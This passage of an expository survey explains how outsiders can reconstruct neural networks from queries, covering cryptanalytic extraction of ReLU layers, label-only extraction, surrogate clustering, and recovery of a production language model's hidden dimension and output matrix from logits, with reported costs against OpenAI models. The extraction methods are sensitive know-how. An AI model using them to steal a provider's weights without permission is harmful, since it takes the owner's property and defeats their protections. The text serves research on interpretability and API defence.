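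Recovery goes layer by layer. The outsider looks for changes of slope along lines through the input space, and attributes the boundaries that stay straight to the first layer. Knowing the first layer, they can calculate its output for any query. The second layer's boundaries are straight when plotted against those outputs instead of the original inputs, so the outsider can repeat the procedure. Any error in one layer carries over to the next. Using this method, Rolnick and Körding reconstructed the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, but the second layer only of networks with two.

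In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated the task as code-breaking, because a neural network alternates linear and nonlinear steps much as many ciphers do. They recovered each unit's weights up to sign and scale, and then worked out the signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues report in *Navigating the Deep* (2025) that this method extracted a network with 100,000 parameters, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, in less than an hour with about three million queries. But the time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of units, and in practice nobody got past the third hidden layer. A 2024 claim to have extracted eight layers of 256 units concerned only the signs, and assumed the attacker already had the rest of each weight.

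### Eight layers of eight units

Liu and colleagues found two reasons why recovery had stalled. First, in deeper layers, so many units are inactive around a given query that the equations for the next layer's weights have no unique solution. They dealt with this by obtaining more independent equations. Second, bends from later layers can look like bends from the layer under study, so they filtered them out.

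Their access was generous. They knew the architecture, could submit any real-valued input, and received the complete raw output, computed with 64-bit arithmetic. Under these conditions they extracted two networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each, without any help from the true weights:

- For a network trained on MNIST, the relative error was at most 0.003% on 75% of the test inputs. This took about 300 million queries and less than two hours on a desktop processor.
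- For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the relative error was at most 0.04% on 74% of the test inputs. This took about 930 million queries and 19 and a half hours.

The MNIST network has only 6,793 parameters, so recovering it took about 44,000 queries per parameter. The test inputs were random points with every coordinate between -1,000 and 1,000, and would look like static rather than digits. The figures therefore measure how well the copy matches the original network across that range, which may differ from how well it matches on images of digits.

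Liu and colleagues recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect the MNIST network's output, but this figure mostly reflects the first layer, which has about 93% of the network's weights because each of its eight units takes 784 pixels as input. In the last four hidden layers, the share recovered was between 85% and 93%. Some of the missing weights matter a good deal. One weight in the seventh layer is used for 11% of inputs, but the earlier of the two units it connects is inactive at every point where the later one switches on or off. The weight therefore has no effect on the bends that the method examines, so more queries of the same kind would not recover it.

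Wider layers made the task harder. On a network with 16 units in each of its eight hidden layers, the extraction stopped at the seventh layer, where it found only 12 of the 16 units, and those imprecisely. Liu and colleagues say rounding errors are the main remaining obstacle, which suggests that units would be even harder to recover from a black box that rounded its outputs.

### When only labels come back

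If a black box returns only a label, queries can't measure its slopes directly, but they can still locate the boundary between two labels. This boundary can also bend where it crosses a unit's boundary. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues used these bends to extract networks from labels alone. They argued that the number of queries need not grow exponentially with the number of units or layers.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this because of units that are almost always active. If every value of x that reaches a unit lies between 0 and 10, then ReLU(x + 5) equals x + 5, and the unit never produces a bend. A unit that is always inactive can be ignored because it contributes nothing, but an always-active one affects every later layer. In the trained networks they examined, the number of queries needed to make some units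 switch grew exponentially with depth. If a unit never switches, even an exponential number of queries won't recover it this way.

As a partial remedy, they propose inferring the effect of such a unit from the bends of units in the next layer. The resulting copy gives the right outputs as long as the unit stays active, but it may not contain the original unit. Such a copy might be good enough for someone who wants to steal the model, but not for someone who wants to know its features.

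Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, show how much these two aims can differ. They recover the directions of as many units' weights as they can, then train the rest of a copy on the black box's labels. In 40 runs on their two smallest artificial networks, the copy gave the same label as the original on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 inputs not used to build it. On two networks trained on CIFAR-10, agreement was only 56% and 58%.

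Even these results needed more than labels. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that the code reads gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights. In one test on a small ReLU network, removing the code's access to the exact gap between logits reduced the number of weight directions it accepted from 142 to 24, out of 256. When one step could no longer use the true weights to determine the units' signs, the code got more signs wrong, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the original.

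High agreement therefore does not show that the recovered units are correct. Labels also constrain the network less than numerical outputs do, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change which is largest.

Outsiders may not always need to know the architecture. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) study convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights to each patch of an image. A recovered unit has nonzero weights only for the pixels in its patch, so the pattern of zeros shows how large the grid is and how far it moves between patches. The researchers recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, whether they used raw outputs or labels.

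### Clustering units across surrogates

Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, recover units by comparing surrogates instead of looking for bends. They train several surrogates to imitate the black box, each with more units than it needs, and look for units that recur across the surrogates. If the black box has no redundant units, a surrogate that matches it perfectly must contain a copy of each one, up to sign and scale. The surrogate's remaining units are either extra copies or units whose effects cancel out or add up to something trivial, such as a constant.

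For example, two surrogates with five units each could both reproduce f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 3):

- One has units that bend at 1, 1, 3, 7 and 7. The two at 1 share the work of ReLU(x − 1), and the two at 7 cancel each other.
- The other has units that bend at 1, 3, 3, −2 and −2. The two at 3 share the work of 2 ReLU(x − 3), and the two at −2 cancel each other.

The bends at 1 and 3 occur in both surrogates because f requires them. The bends at 7 and −2 are accidents of training and occur in only one each. In practice no surrogate matches perfectly, so Martinelli and colleagues look for approximate recurrence, in four steps:

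1. They query the black box on a set of inputs and train wider and wider surrogates on its numerical outputs, until they find a width at which the error comes close to zero.
2. They train several surrogates of that width, starting from different random weights.
3. They pool the first-layer units of all the surrogates and cluster them by their incoming weights. For ReLU units they compare only the directions of the weights, because of the scaling symmetry. They discard clusters that are too small, which contain units that did not recur, and clusters whose members point in different directions. From each remaining cluster they keep one unit, taken from the surrogate with the lowest error.
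4. They adjust the weights of the reconstructed network to reduce any remaining error.

If the black box has more hidden layers, they train new, shallower surrogates on the outputs of the layer they just recovered and repeat the clustering before the final adjustment.

They first tested the method on 150 artificial networks designed to be hard to imitate, each with one hidden layer of two, four or eight units. Using surrogates four times as wide as the originals, they identified 118 of the networks, with errors no larger than the computer's rounding error. The recovered networks had exactly the right number of units in 111 cases and at most four extra in the other seven. Most failures were networks with many units relative to their number of inputs, for which even wide surrogates were hard to train to zero error in reasonable time.

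The extra width was important. For one network with four inputs and four hidden units, none of 20 surrogates of the same size reached zero error. The method recovered exactly four units when it started from surrogates at least twice as wide.

On networks trained on MNIST, the match was close but not perfect. For a network with 256 hidden units and an activation function chosen for its lack of symmetry, Martinelli and colleagues recovered 258 units, whose weights differed in direction from those of their counterparts by about one degree on average. For a ReLU network with 64 units, they recovered about 72. Their reconstruction of an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 units each had four extra units in the last hidden layer. ReLU did worst on CIFAR-10, where the reconstruction of a 64-unit network had nearly twice as many units as the original, and an outsider could not tell which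 were surplus.

The queries don't have to resemble the training data. Martinelli and colleagues recovered a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits about as well when they queried it with pictures of clothes. However, they needed the numerical scores behind each label, and they did not determine how many queries are enough or which inputs are most informative.

Expand-and-Cluster comes closest here to eggsyntax's hunch that clustering might find what a model has learned. It discovers units that nobody named beforehand, but it clusters the weights of surrogates, which the investigator can read, rather than the black box's outputs. It also relies on certain units recurring in any surrogate that matches the black box exactly, so it needs all the conditions under which a function determines its units.

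Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Neurome*, dispute that surrogates have to be oversized. They train a population of copies exactly the size of the black box, and choose the queries on which the copies disagree most. They assume that the architecture is known, and that the black box started from random weights of a standard size and learned by gradient descent. Nearly all real networks meet the second assumption, which excludes most of the settings that make the problem hard in theory. They recovered a network with 1.6 million parameters and one hidden layer, using 5.5 million queries, and a smaller network with five hidden layers. The largest error in any weight was about 0.0001.

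Success depended on the network's shape. Networks whose layers narrowed gradually were the easiest to recover, while recovery sometimes failed when the layers narrowed too fast or too slowly. Goldfeder and colleagues also list a far smaller maximum error, 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, for the 2020 code-breaking method on a network with 100,000 parameters, but they could not get its published code to finish on a network of that size.

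### The distance to language models

Goldfeder and colleagues needed about 3.4 queries per parameter for the largest network they recovered. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 100,000 times as many as that network. At the same rate, recovering GPT-3 would take about 600 billion queries, but there is no evidence that the rate would hold in a network so much larger and deeper.

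Language models pose obstacles besides their size. Methods that look for bends must change the input in tiny steps, which is impossible with typed text. They also need precise numerical outputs, but many language models return only words. Transformers contain components that the ReLU theorems do not cover, and often use smooth activation functions that have no sharp bends. Expand-and-Cluster can handle smooth functions, but Martinelli and colleagues say that someone must first work out the symmetries of networks with residual connections, which transformers have. Researchers have recovered the last layer of some commercial language models, but they used the structure of the models' output probabilities.

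If an outsider recovered every unit of a black-box MNIST network with 64 hidden units, they would have 64 lists of 784 weights, with one weight per pixel, along with the biases and outgoing weights. They could then calculate how strongly any image activates each unit and how that unit affects the output. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues observe that interpreting a hidden layer is more meaningful if the function allows only one version of it. But the outsider would still have to interpret the units, and a unit that responds to a loop in some digits and a slanted stroke in others may not represent anything that has a name.

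## What do a language model's output probabilities reveal?

A language model's last step is much simpler than the steps before it. After processing a text, the model has a last hidden vector g, made up of h numbers. It multiplies g by a matrix W, which has one row of h weights for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits, z = Wg. Because this step is linear, an outsider who receives all the logits can work backwards from them without the tiny input changes needed to extract ReLU units. The outsider learns about directions rather than units, and at first only about directions in the last hidden vector.

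### Counting the hidden dimensions

Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and a hidden vector g of two numbers, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). If g is (3, 1), the logits are 3, 1, 4 and 2. If g is (2, 5), they are 2, 5, 7 and −3. The third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the first minus the second. All four logits come from the two numbers in g, so they vary along only two directions.

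The same holds for any number of tokens. If the logit vectors from n queries are the rows of a table Q, and the hidden vectors that produced them are the rows of a table H, then Q = HWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. H has only h columns, so the rows of Q span at most h independent directions. They span exactly h if the prompts are varied enough and no column of W is redundant. In practice, h is far smaller than the vocabulary. The LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and between 4,096 and 8,192 hidden dimensions.

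An outsider can therefore find the hidden dimension h by sending more than h prompts and applying SVD to the logits. Rounding makes the surplus singular values tiny instead of zero, so the outsider looks for the sharpest drop from one singular value to the next. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six open models. For one with 2,048 hidden dimensions, the number of sizeable singular values grew with the number of prompts only until it reached 2,048.

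The estimated number of hidden dimensions was within one of the true number for five of the six models. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768. A direct check of its activations found only 757 distinct directions at the usual numerical precision. The other 11 appeared at higher precision, but with much smaller singular values. The method therefore counts the dimensions that noticeably affect the output, which can be fewer than the model was built with.

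Log-probabilities work as well as logits if the outsider has them for every token. For a given prompt, each token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens, so subtracting the average log-probability over all tokens removes the constant.

### Recovering the last layer

SVD of the same table also yields W multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix G. Further queries cannot determine G from the linear step alone, because (WG)(G⁻¹g) = Wg. Networks A and B likewise had different hidden layers but the same outputs.

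Knowing more about the architecture narrows the possibilities. Most language models normalise the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last step. If h were 2, the hidden vectors would lie on a circle, and the logits on an ellipse. The ellipse's shape shows how W stretches the circle, so the only changes of axes left are rotations and reflections, which map the circle onto itself. For h = 2,048, this reduces the number of unknowns in G from about 4.2 million to 2.1 million. Carlini and colleagues proved that recovery up to rotation and reflection is possible, but had an efficient algorithm only for recovery up to an arbitrary invertible matrix. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) fitted the ellipsoid for a toy model with h = 64 and recovered W up to rotation and reflection, to within rounding error.

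Assuming that the weights are stored at low precision could in principle remove even the rotation. Providers often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, which allows only 16 or 256 values, and Carlini and colleagues point out that only one choice of G should give a matrix made entirely of permitted values. But nobody knows an efficient general method for the class of problems that includes finding this G.

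### Five commercial models

Carlini and colleagues were the first to extract precise information about the internals of a deployed transformer. With OpenAI's permission, they queried five of the models that it offered on 1 January 2024:

| Model | Hidden dimensions | Cost of finding the number | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
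| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimension counts and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered W only for ada and babbage, and chose not to try for the others. With the best G, the typical error in a weight was below 0.0007. For comparison, random weights would have been off by about 0.02 in the open models.

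The scores also revealed which kind of normalisation the models use. LayerNorm, one of two common kinds, first subtracts the average of the hidden vector's entries. The hidden vectors lose one dimension as a result, which causes an extra drop in the singular values once the outsider has subtracted the average logits over all prompts. Carlini and colleagues found this drop in both ada and babbage.

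OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The rank argument requires scores for more than h tokens on every prompt, but in 2026 OpenAI returns at most 20 and Anthropic returns none. A table with 20 columns can show at most 20 independent directions. It would also have gaps, because the 20 most likely tokens change from prompt to prompt.

A provider that returned every logit could still disguise the model. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look as if it had 1,024 dimensions by adding small random contributions to its logits along extra directions. Adding independent noise to each logit protects W better than it protects the number of dimensions. In Khilar's toy model, the number of dimensions could still be recovered when the noise was about as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered W grew in proportion to the noise.

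### Equal probabilities and linear maps

The SVD argument concerns what an outsider can compute from one model. A related theorem compares two models. Suppose both compute probabilities from h hidden numbers as described above, and both give every token the same probability after every text. Let g(x) and g′(x) be their last hidden vectors on a text x. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, if a diversity condition holds, there is a single invertible matrix A such that g′(x) = Ag(x) for every x.

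The proof is short. For two tokens a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (w(a) − w(b))·g(x), because the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one cancels. Models with equal probabilities have equal ratios, so

(w(a) − w(b))·g(x) = (w′(a) − w′(b))·g′(x).

For h pairs of tokens (a, b), the differences w(a) − w(b) form the columns of a matrix L, and the differences w′(a) − w′(b) form the columns of L′. Then Lᵀg(x) = L′ᵀg′(x). If L and L′ are invertible, g′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀg(x), and the matrix (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every x.

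The diversity condition requires h pairs of tokens for which L and L′ are invertible. This takes at least h + 1 tokens, and language models easily have enough, with about 50,000 in GPT-2's vocabulary. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* treats diversity as a requirement on the model more than on the data, since it amounts to the output matrix having full rank.

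Small classifiers often fail the condition. Braun and colleagues could arrange the hidden layer of a digit classifier into a picture of elephants because the classifier's ten label scores did not determine the values of its 1,024 hidden units. A language model's last hidden vector cannot be rearranged this way without changing the output probabilities, unless a linear map produces the new arrangement. The theorem does not cover earlier layers.

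In practice, separately trained models never have exactly the same output probabilities, but Roeder and colleagues found that they can still come close to the linear relation. They trained the same kind of word-prediction model twice on the same text, with only two hidden dimensions so that they could plot the results. The two plots looked different, but a single linear map made them nearly match.

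### What an unknown linear map preserves

Suppose the vectors for "easy", "easiest", "lucky" and "luckiest" are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The step from "easy" to "easiest" equals the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". The linear map that sends (x, y) to (x + y, 10y) changes the vectors to (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 10) and (2, 10). The two steps are still equal, but "easy" and "lucky", which were 1 apart, are now about 10 apart.

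An invertible linear map preserves such parallel steps, the number of dimensions, and whether a flat boundary separates two groups of points. But it can change distances, and therefore clusters, as with networks A and C. An outsider who could recover the hidden vectors up to rotation would get the same clusters as someone inside the company.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, worked out which linear patterns all models with the same probabilities must share. They showed that the steps between two pairs of tokens are parallel, as far as the outputs are concerned, exactly when the log-ratios of the tokens' probabilities are proportional:

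log [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = β log [p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s)]

for every text s, with the same number β each time. An outsider with log-probabilities can check this on as many texts as they like, without ever computing W. They could also look for it without naming any words in advance, by searching for pairs of tokens whose log-ratios rise and fall together. This would be feature discovery from outputs alone, though 50,000 tokens form about 1.25 billion pairs.

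Other patterns concern whole texts. Suppose we add the question "Is the text written in English?" to the end of a text and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In some models, the part of the hidden vector relevant to the answer is a linear function, plus a constant, of the hidden vector before the question. A weighted sum of the earlier vector's entries then predicts how the model will answer. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, if one model has this pattern, so does every model with the same output probabilities.

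An outsider who has all the logits for a text has its last hidden vector in unknown coordinates. Researchers who can see activations often look for a property by training a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts whether the property is present. The outsider could do the same for the last hidden vector without knowing G, because training would adjust the probe's weights to account for G.

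Marconato and colleagues also cover models that fail the diversity condition or differ in their number of hidden dimensions. In such models, part of the hidden vector may have no effect on the output. Two models with the same probabilities then need to match linearly only in the part that affects the output, and the rest can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. The part that affects the output has the same number of dimensions in every model with the same probabilities.

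Real models appear more regular than this requires. Researchers have often seen parallel steps in PCA plots of hidden vectors, which large differences in the ineffective part would have obscured. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the choice of width, architecture or training method keeps those differences small, but their theorems do not explain why.

These results don't show which directions are features. A space of 2,048 dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and nearly all of them correspond to nothing in particular. The equal steps in the example are informative because someone recognises what "easiest" and "luckiest" have in common. Knowing the space narrows down where a feature could be, but finding one still requires a property to probe for or another assumption, such as that only a few features are active at a time.

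### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

An outsider's copy of a model will never match it exactly, so it matters whether the linear relation holds approximately when the probabilities agree approximately. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models' probabilities can be close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence without the relation holding even approximately. KL divergence is a standard measure that averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities, and it is zero only when the probabilities are equal.

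KL divergence weights each label's term by its probability, so it can be small even when two models disagree about unlikely labels. Suppose that for a picture of a cat, one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.998, "dog" 0.0015 and "ship" 0.0005, and another model swaps the last two probabilities, so that cats are closer to dogs in the first model and to ships in the second. The KL divergence is only about 0.001, because both models nearly always answer "cat". But the log-ratio of "dog" to "ship" is 1.1 in the first model and −1.1 in the second, and the proof of the linear theorem depends on such ratios.

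Nielsen and colleagues turned this into a general construction. They start with a model in which each input's hidden vector is closest in direction to the row of weights for its most likely label. To build a second model, they reassign the rows among the labels and move the hidden vectors with them, so each input keeps its most likely label but clusters of inputs have different neighbours. Lengthening the rows in both models then makes them more confident in the same labels, so the KL divergence between their outputs shrinks towards zero, but the hidden vectors don't change. In a simulation, lengthening the rows from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the two models' hidden vectors, which is 1 when one set is an exact linear transformation of the other, never exceeded 0.001.

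They found a similar but much less extreme effect when they trained an image classifier with a two-dimensional hidden vector several times on CIFAR-10. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another, between the cars and the horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their canonical correlation was only 0.55. This shows that equally good models can have different representations. The result is weaker evidence about models that behave alike, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1, which is not small. Each of the ten clusters also has few possible neighbours in a plane, so a wider hidden vector might have reduced such rearrangements.

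Nielsen and colleagues repair the guarantee by defining a distance that compares log-probabilities without weighting them by the probabilities. For each label, they divide each model's log-probabilities by a measure of how much they typically vary across inputs, then calculate the standard deviation across inputs of the difference between the models. They repeat this with inputs and labels exchanged, and the distance is essentially the largest result. If it is at most ε, the hidden vectors differ from a linear match by at most 2hε, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simulation with lengthened rows, the distance correctly reflected the mismatch, staying at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell sharply.

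The guarantee is hard to use. A bound of 1 or more is uninformative, so ε must be below 1/(2h). That limit is 0.25 for the CIFAR-10 models, whose distance was about 1.55, and it would be about 0.0002 for a model with 2,048 hidden dimensions. Computing the distance also requires scores for all the labels but one. Nielsen and colleagues note that their bound is not tight. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks had both smaller distances and more similar representations.

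The scores of unlikely tokens help an outsider infer how a language model arranges its hidden vectors. In most contexts only a few next tokens are plausible, so a copy can reproduce nearly everything the model is likely to write while arranging its hidden vectors differently. An interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens leaves out most of the scores that would reveal this difference.

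### Below the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past the last layer, because the earlier layers are nonlinear. Khilar's toy model shows what remains hidden in those layers. Its inputs vary in only 8 of 64 dimensions. A block of 32 hidden units processes each input and adds the result to it, and the sum then passes through normalisation and the last layer.

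The hidden vectors in this model vary in only eight ways, but SVD of the logits gives 40 dimensions. This is because the block bends the eight-dimensional surface so that it no longer fits in an eight-dimensional flat space, just as a circle has one dimension but does not fit in a line. Khilar applied PCA to small neighbourhoods of the recovered hidden vectors, where the surface is nearly flat, and found seven or eight dimensions. An outsider could therefore learn from the logits that something nonlinear lies below the last layer, and roughly how many dimensions of content pass through it.

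They could not recover the block itself. The 2,048 weights into its units have 2,048 degrees of freedom, and 1,792 of these (87.5%) have no effect on any output because they determine only how the units respond in the 56 dimensions that the inputs never enter. Khilar also added two units whose effects cancel, and the outputs stayed the same up to rounding error.

The 87.5% figure follows from letting the inputs vary in only 8 of 64 dimensions. If they varied in all 64, none of these weights would be free for this reason. The figure is therefore not an estimate for real language models, where nobody has worked out how much of the earlier layers the outputs determine. Nielsen and colleagues note that whether intermediate representations are identifiable is an open problem.

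### From the next token to whole continuations

Another approach ignores the layers and examines how a text's past affects everything that might follow. Theorists have used this idea for decades to define a system's state. Suppose a machine reads the letters a and b and reports whether the number of a's so far is even. The number is odd after either "ab" or "bba", so if the same letters follow, the machine's reports will be the same in both cases. An outsider who made a table with pasts as rows, futures as columns and the machine's reports as entries would find only two different rows, and clustering them would sort all possible pasts into two groups.

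The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, states the general rule that the smallest machine with the same behaviour has as many states as there are different rows. In 1966 B. L. Ho and Rudolf Kalman gave a method for linear systems, whose state is a vector. The rank of a table of past inputs by future outputs is the smallest dimension that vector can have, and factorising the table recovers a system with a state of that dimension, up to an invertible change of axes.

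Both results describe the smallest system with a given behaviour. A larger machine could count the a's, work out whether the count was even only when it had to report, and produce the same table.

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables of this kind for language models. Each row is a history (the beginning of a text), and each column pairs a future (a possible continuation) with one token. Each entry is the token's logit after the history followed by the future, minus the average logit over all tokens.

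A toy language model shows how such a table can have low rank. Suppose its only tokens are a and b. After a string with an even number of a's, the logit is 1 for a and −1 for b. After an odd number, the two logits are swapped. Appending the same future to two histories gives the same logits if the histories both have an even number of a's or both have an odd number, and logits of opposite sign otherwise. Every row of the table is therefore either the same as the first row or its negative, so the table has rank 1, however many histories and futures it includes.

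The last layer does not guarantee low rank across many futures. It limits the scores after any one future to at most h dimensions, but those dimensions could differ for each future, so the limit for a thousand futures is a thousand times h.

### How low is the rank?

Golowich and colleagues examined five open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters: two sizes of OLMo, a Llama model, a Gemma model and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They took histories and futures from encyclopedia passages, and also tried scientific papers, code, mathematics and web pages. The largest tables had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. A table that size would have about ten trillion entries if it covered the whole vocabulary, so they kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each future.

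The singular values declined gradually, with no sharp drop like the one that reveals h. The i-th value was roughly proportional to 1/i^α, and α was usually slightly above ½. If α is above ½, then for any given error, some fixed rank is enough to approximate the table, however large it grows, whereas if α is below ½, the rank has to grow in proportion to the table. The pattern was nearly the same in tables with up to 16 times fewer entries, which suggests that it would continue in larger ones. OLMo's smaller model had an α of only 0.37 before training, so it learned this structure during training.

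This result fits the term "low rank" only loosely, though. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, α was 0.536. In Golowich and colleagues' formula, the guaranteed error is then proportional to the rank to the power −0.036, so halving it would take a rank more than 200 million times as high. A few directions capture a good deal of the table, but it has no definite number of dimensions that an outsider could identify.

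The directions seem to reflect meaning. Golowich and colleagues matched histories to those with the closest rows, and most of the pairs they show were about similar things. They also shuffled the tokens of all the futures into nonsense and found that many of the linear relations between histories stayed the same. If one history's row was close to a weighted sum of other rows for real futures, it tended to be close to the same weighted sum for nonsense futures.

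The researchers tested these relations further by generating text. They expressed the row of a target prompt as a weighted sum of the rows of other prompts, then used the same weights to combine the model's logits for those other prompts, one token at a time. Over 15 tokens, the resulting probabilities were closer to the model's own probabilities for the target prompt than were those of a checkpoint from partway through training, even when the other prompts were shuffled nonsense. This is good evidence that the relations are linear and carry over to new continuations. But the researchers calculated the weights from the model's logits for the target itself, so the result does not show that the other prompts contain the information in the target.

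### A simple model with the same behaviour

Golowich and colleagues proved a counterpart to Ho and Kalman's result. If the complete table has rank at most d wherever one divides the text into history and future, then a simple recurrent model with a state x of d numbers gives exactly the same probabilities. At each step, the model computes the logits as Bx, samples a token, and replaces x with Ax, where the matrix A depends on that token. Both A and B may also depend on the position in the text. Conversely, every such model has tables of rank at most d. For the toy model with tokens a and b, the state is a single number that starts at 1. Each a multiplies it by −1, and each b leaves it unchanged.

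*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an outsider can efficiently learn a model of low logit rank using queries that return the logits of every token after any chosen text. The algorithm produces a model whose probabilities are close to the original's, and the time and number of queries it needs grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. It also works when the rank is only approximately low. Samples of text alone are probably not enough for efficient learning, because learning even some models of rank 2 would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

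The theorem does not yet cover real language models, because it requires the error of the best rank-d approximation to fall as a high power of d. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1, so halving it would require about a thousand times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm had some success imitating an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, which is large for such a small model, the copy produced readable text such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

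### Features or a compact description?

OpenAI confirmed the sizes that Carlini and colleagues found for the last hidden vector. Changing this vector along any direction that W does not map to zero would change the logits, so the outsider has found a space that the model uses, but not the directions in it that encode particular features.

The recurrent model's state may not correspond to anything a transformer computes, because a transformer does not carry a single vector through the text and multiply it by a matrix at each token. Mamba and the transformers have different designs, yet their tables have similar singular values. Golowich and colleagues also found that different models share many of the linear relations between histories. Some of the structure in the tables may therefore come from the language that all the models learned. An outsider would have to compare one model's table with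 the others to find what is peculiar to that model.

If two histories have different rows, they lead to different probabilities later on, so something inside any system with the same behaviour must differ after them. When the system has a small memory, this tells us something about what it stores. The machine that reports on the number of a's, for example, must store something from which it can work out whether the number is even. But a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens within its context, so it doesn't need to work out a property of the history until a future depends on it. Before then, the two histories may differ inside the model only in their words.

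Rows that are close together show which texts the model continues in similar ways, without anyone having to name the groups beforehand. This is the closest that output probabilities come to eggsyntax's hunch about clustering, and it yields candidates for input properties. Someone would still have to name what the texts in a group have in common and test it. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether concepts and features can be extracted from these rows, and their examples of similar histories are only a first check.

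## Can learned directions be found from how the output changes?

If a black box takes numbers as inputs, such as pixel values, an outsider can change them slightly and measure how much the output changes. Repeating this at many points reveals which combinations of inputs the model is most sensitive to, without anyone having to specify the combinations beforehand. Each combination is a weighted sum of the inputs, called an input direction. An input direction is a feature in the sense of a property of the input, rather than a direction in the model's internal activations. Under some conditions, though, input directions also reveal something about the weights of the model's first layer.

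### Multiplying each gradient by itself

Averaging the gradient ∇f(x) over many points can miss a learned direction, because slopes with opposite signs cancel. For example, the function f(x) = (3x₁ + 4x₂)² has the gradient 2(3x₁ + 4x₂) times (3, 4). At (1, 1) the gradient is (42, 56), and at (−1, −1) it is (−42, −56). The average is zero, although the output changes along (3, 4) at both points.

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) avoids this by averaging ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ, the product of each gradient with its own transpose, over the inputs. Reversing a gradient's sign doesn't change this product. For a model with d input variables, the AGOP is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of the slopes along the i-th and j-th variables.

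For any input direction v of length 1, vᵀ(AGOP)v is the average squared slope of the output along v. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) use this in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* to explain why small input changes affect the output most along the AGOP's leading eigenvector. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The leading eigenvector is the one with the largest eigenvalue. SVD of the stacked gradients finds the same eigenvectors.

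If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, the average gradient outer product (AGOP) of (3x₁ + 4x₂)² is 100 times the matrix with rows (9, 12) and (12, 16). Its eigenvalues are 2,500 and 0. The eigenvector for 2,500 is (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4) scaled to length 1, and the output does not change in the perpendicular direction. PCA of the inputs could not single out (0.6, 0.8), because the inputs vary equally in every direction.

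Statisticians worked on this idea long before its recent use with neural networks. *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) credits Samarov with an earlier version of the matrix, and a 2010 thesis by Russi with the term "active subspace methods". An active subspace is the space spanned by the matrix's eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) describes how engineering researchers can use it to vary fewer settings in simulations that require a lot of computation.

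*Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) notes that not every function has an active subspace. The usual way to choose the subspace's dimension is to find the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues. A large gap also means that random sampling can estimate the subspace accurately.

### Estimating gradients from queries

An outsider who doesn't receive gradients can estimate them. For f(x) = (3x₁ + 4x₂)², a query at (1, 1) returns 49 and a query at (1.01, 1) returns 49.4209. The output rose by 0.4209 over a step of 0.01, so the estimated slope along x₁ is 42.09, close to the true value of 42. A query at (1, 1.01) gives an estimate of 56.16 for the slope along x₂, where the true value is 56.

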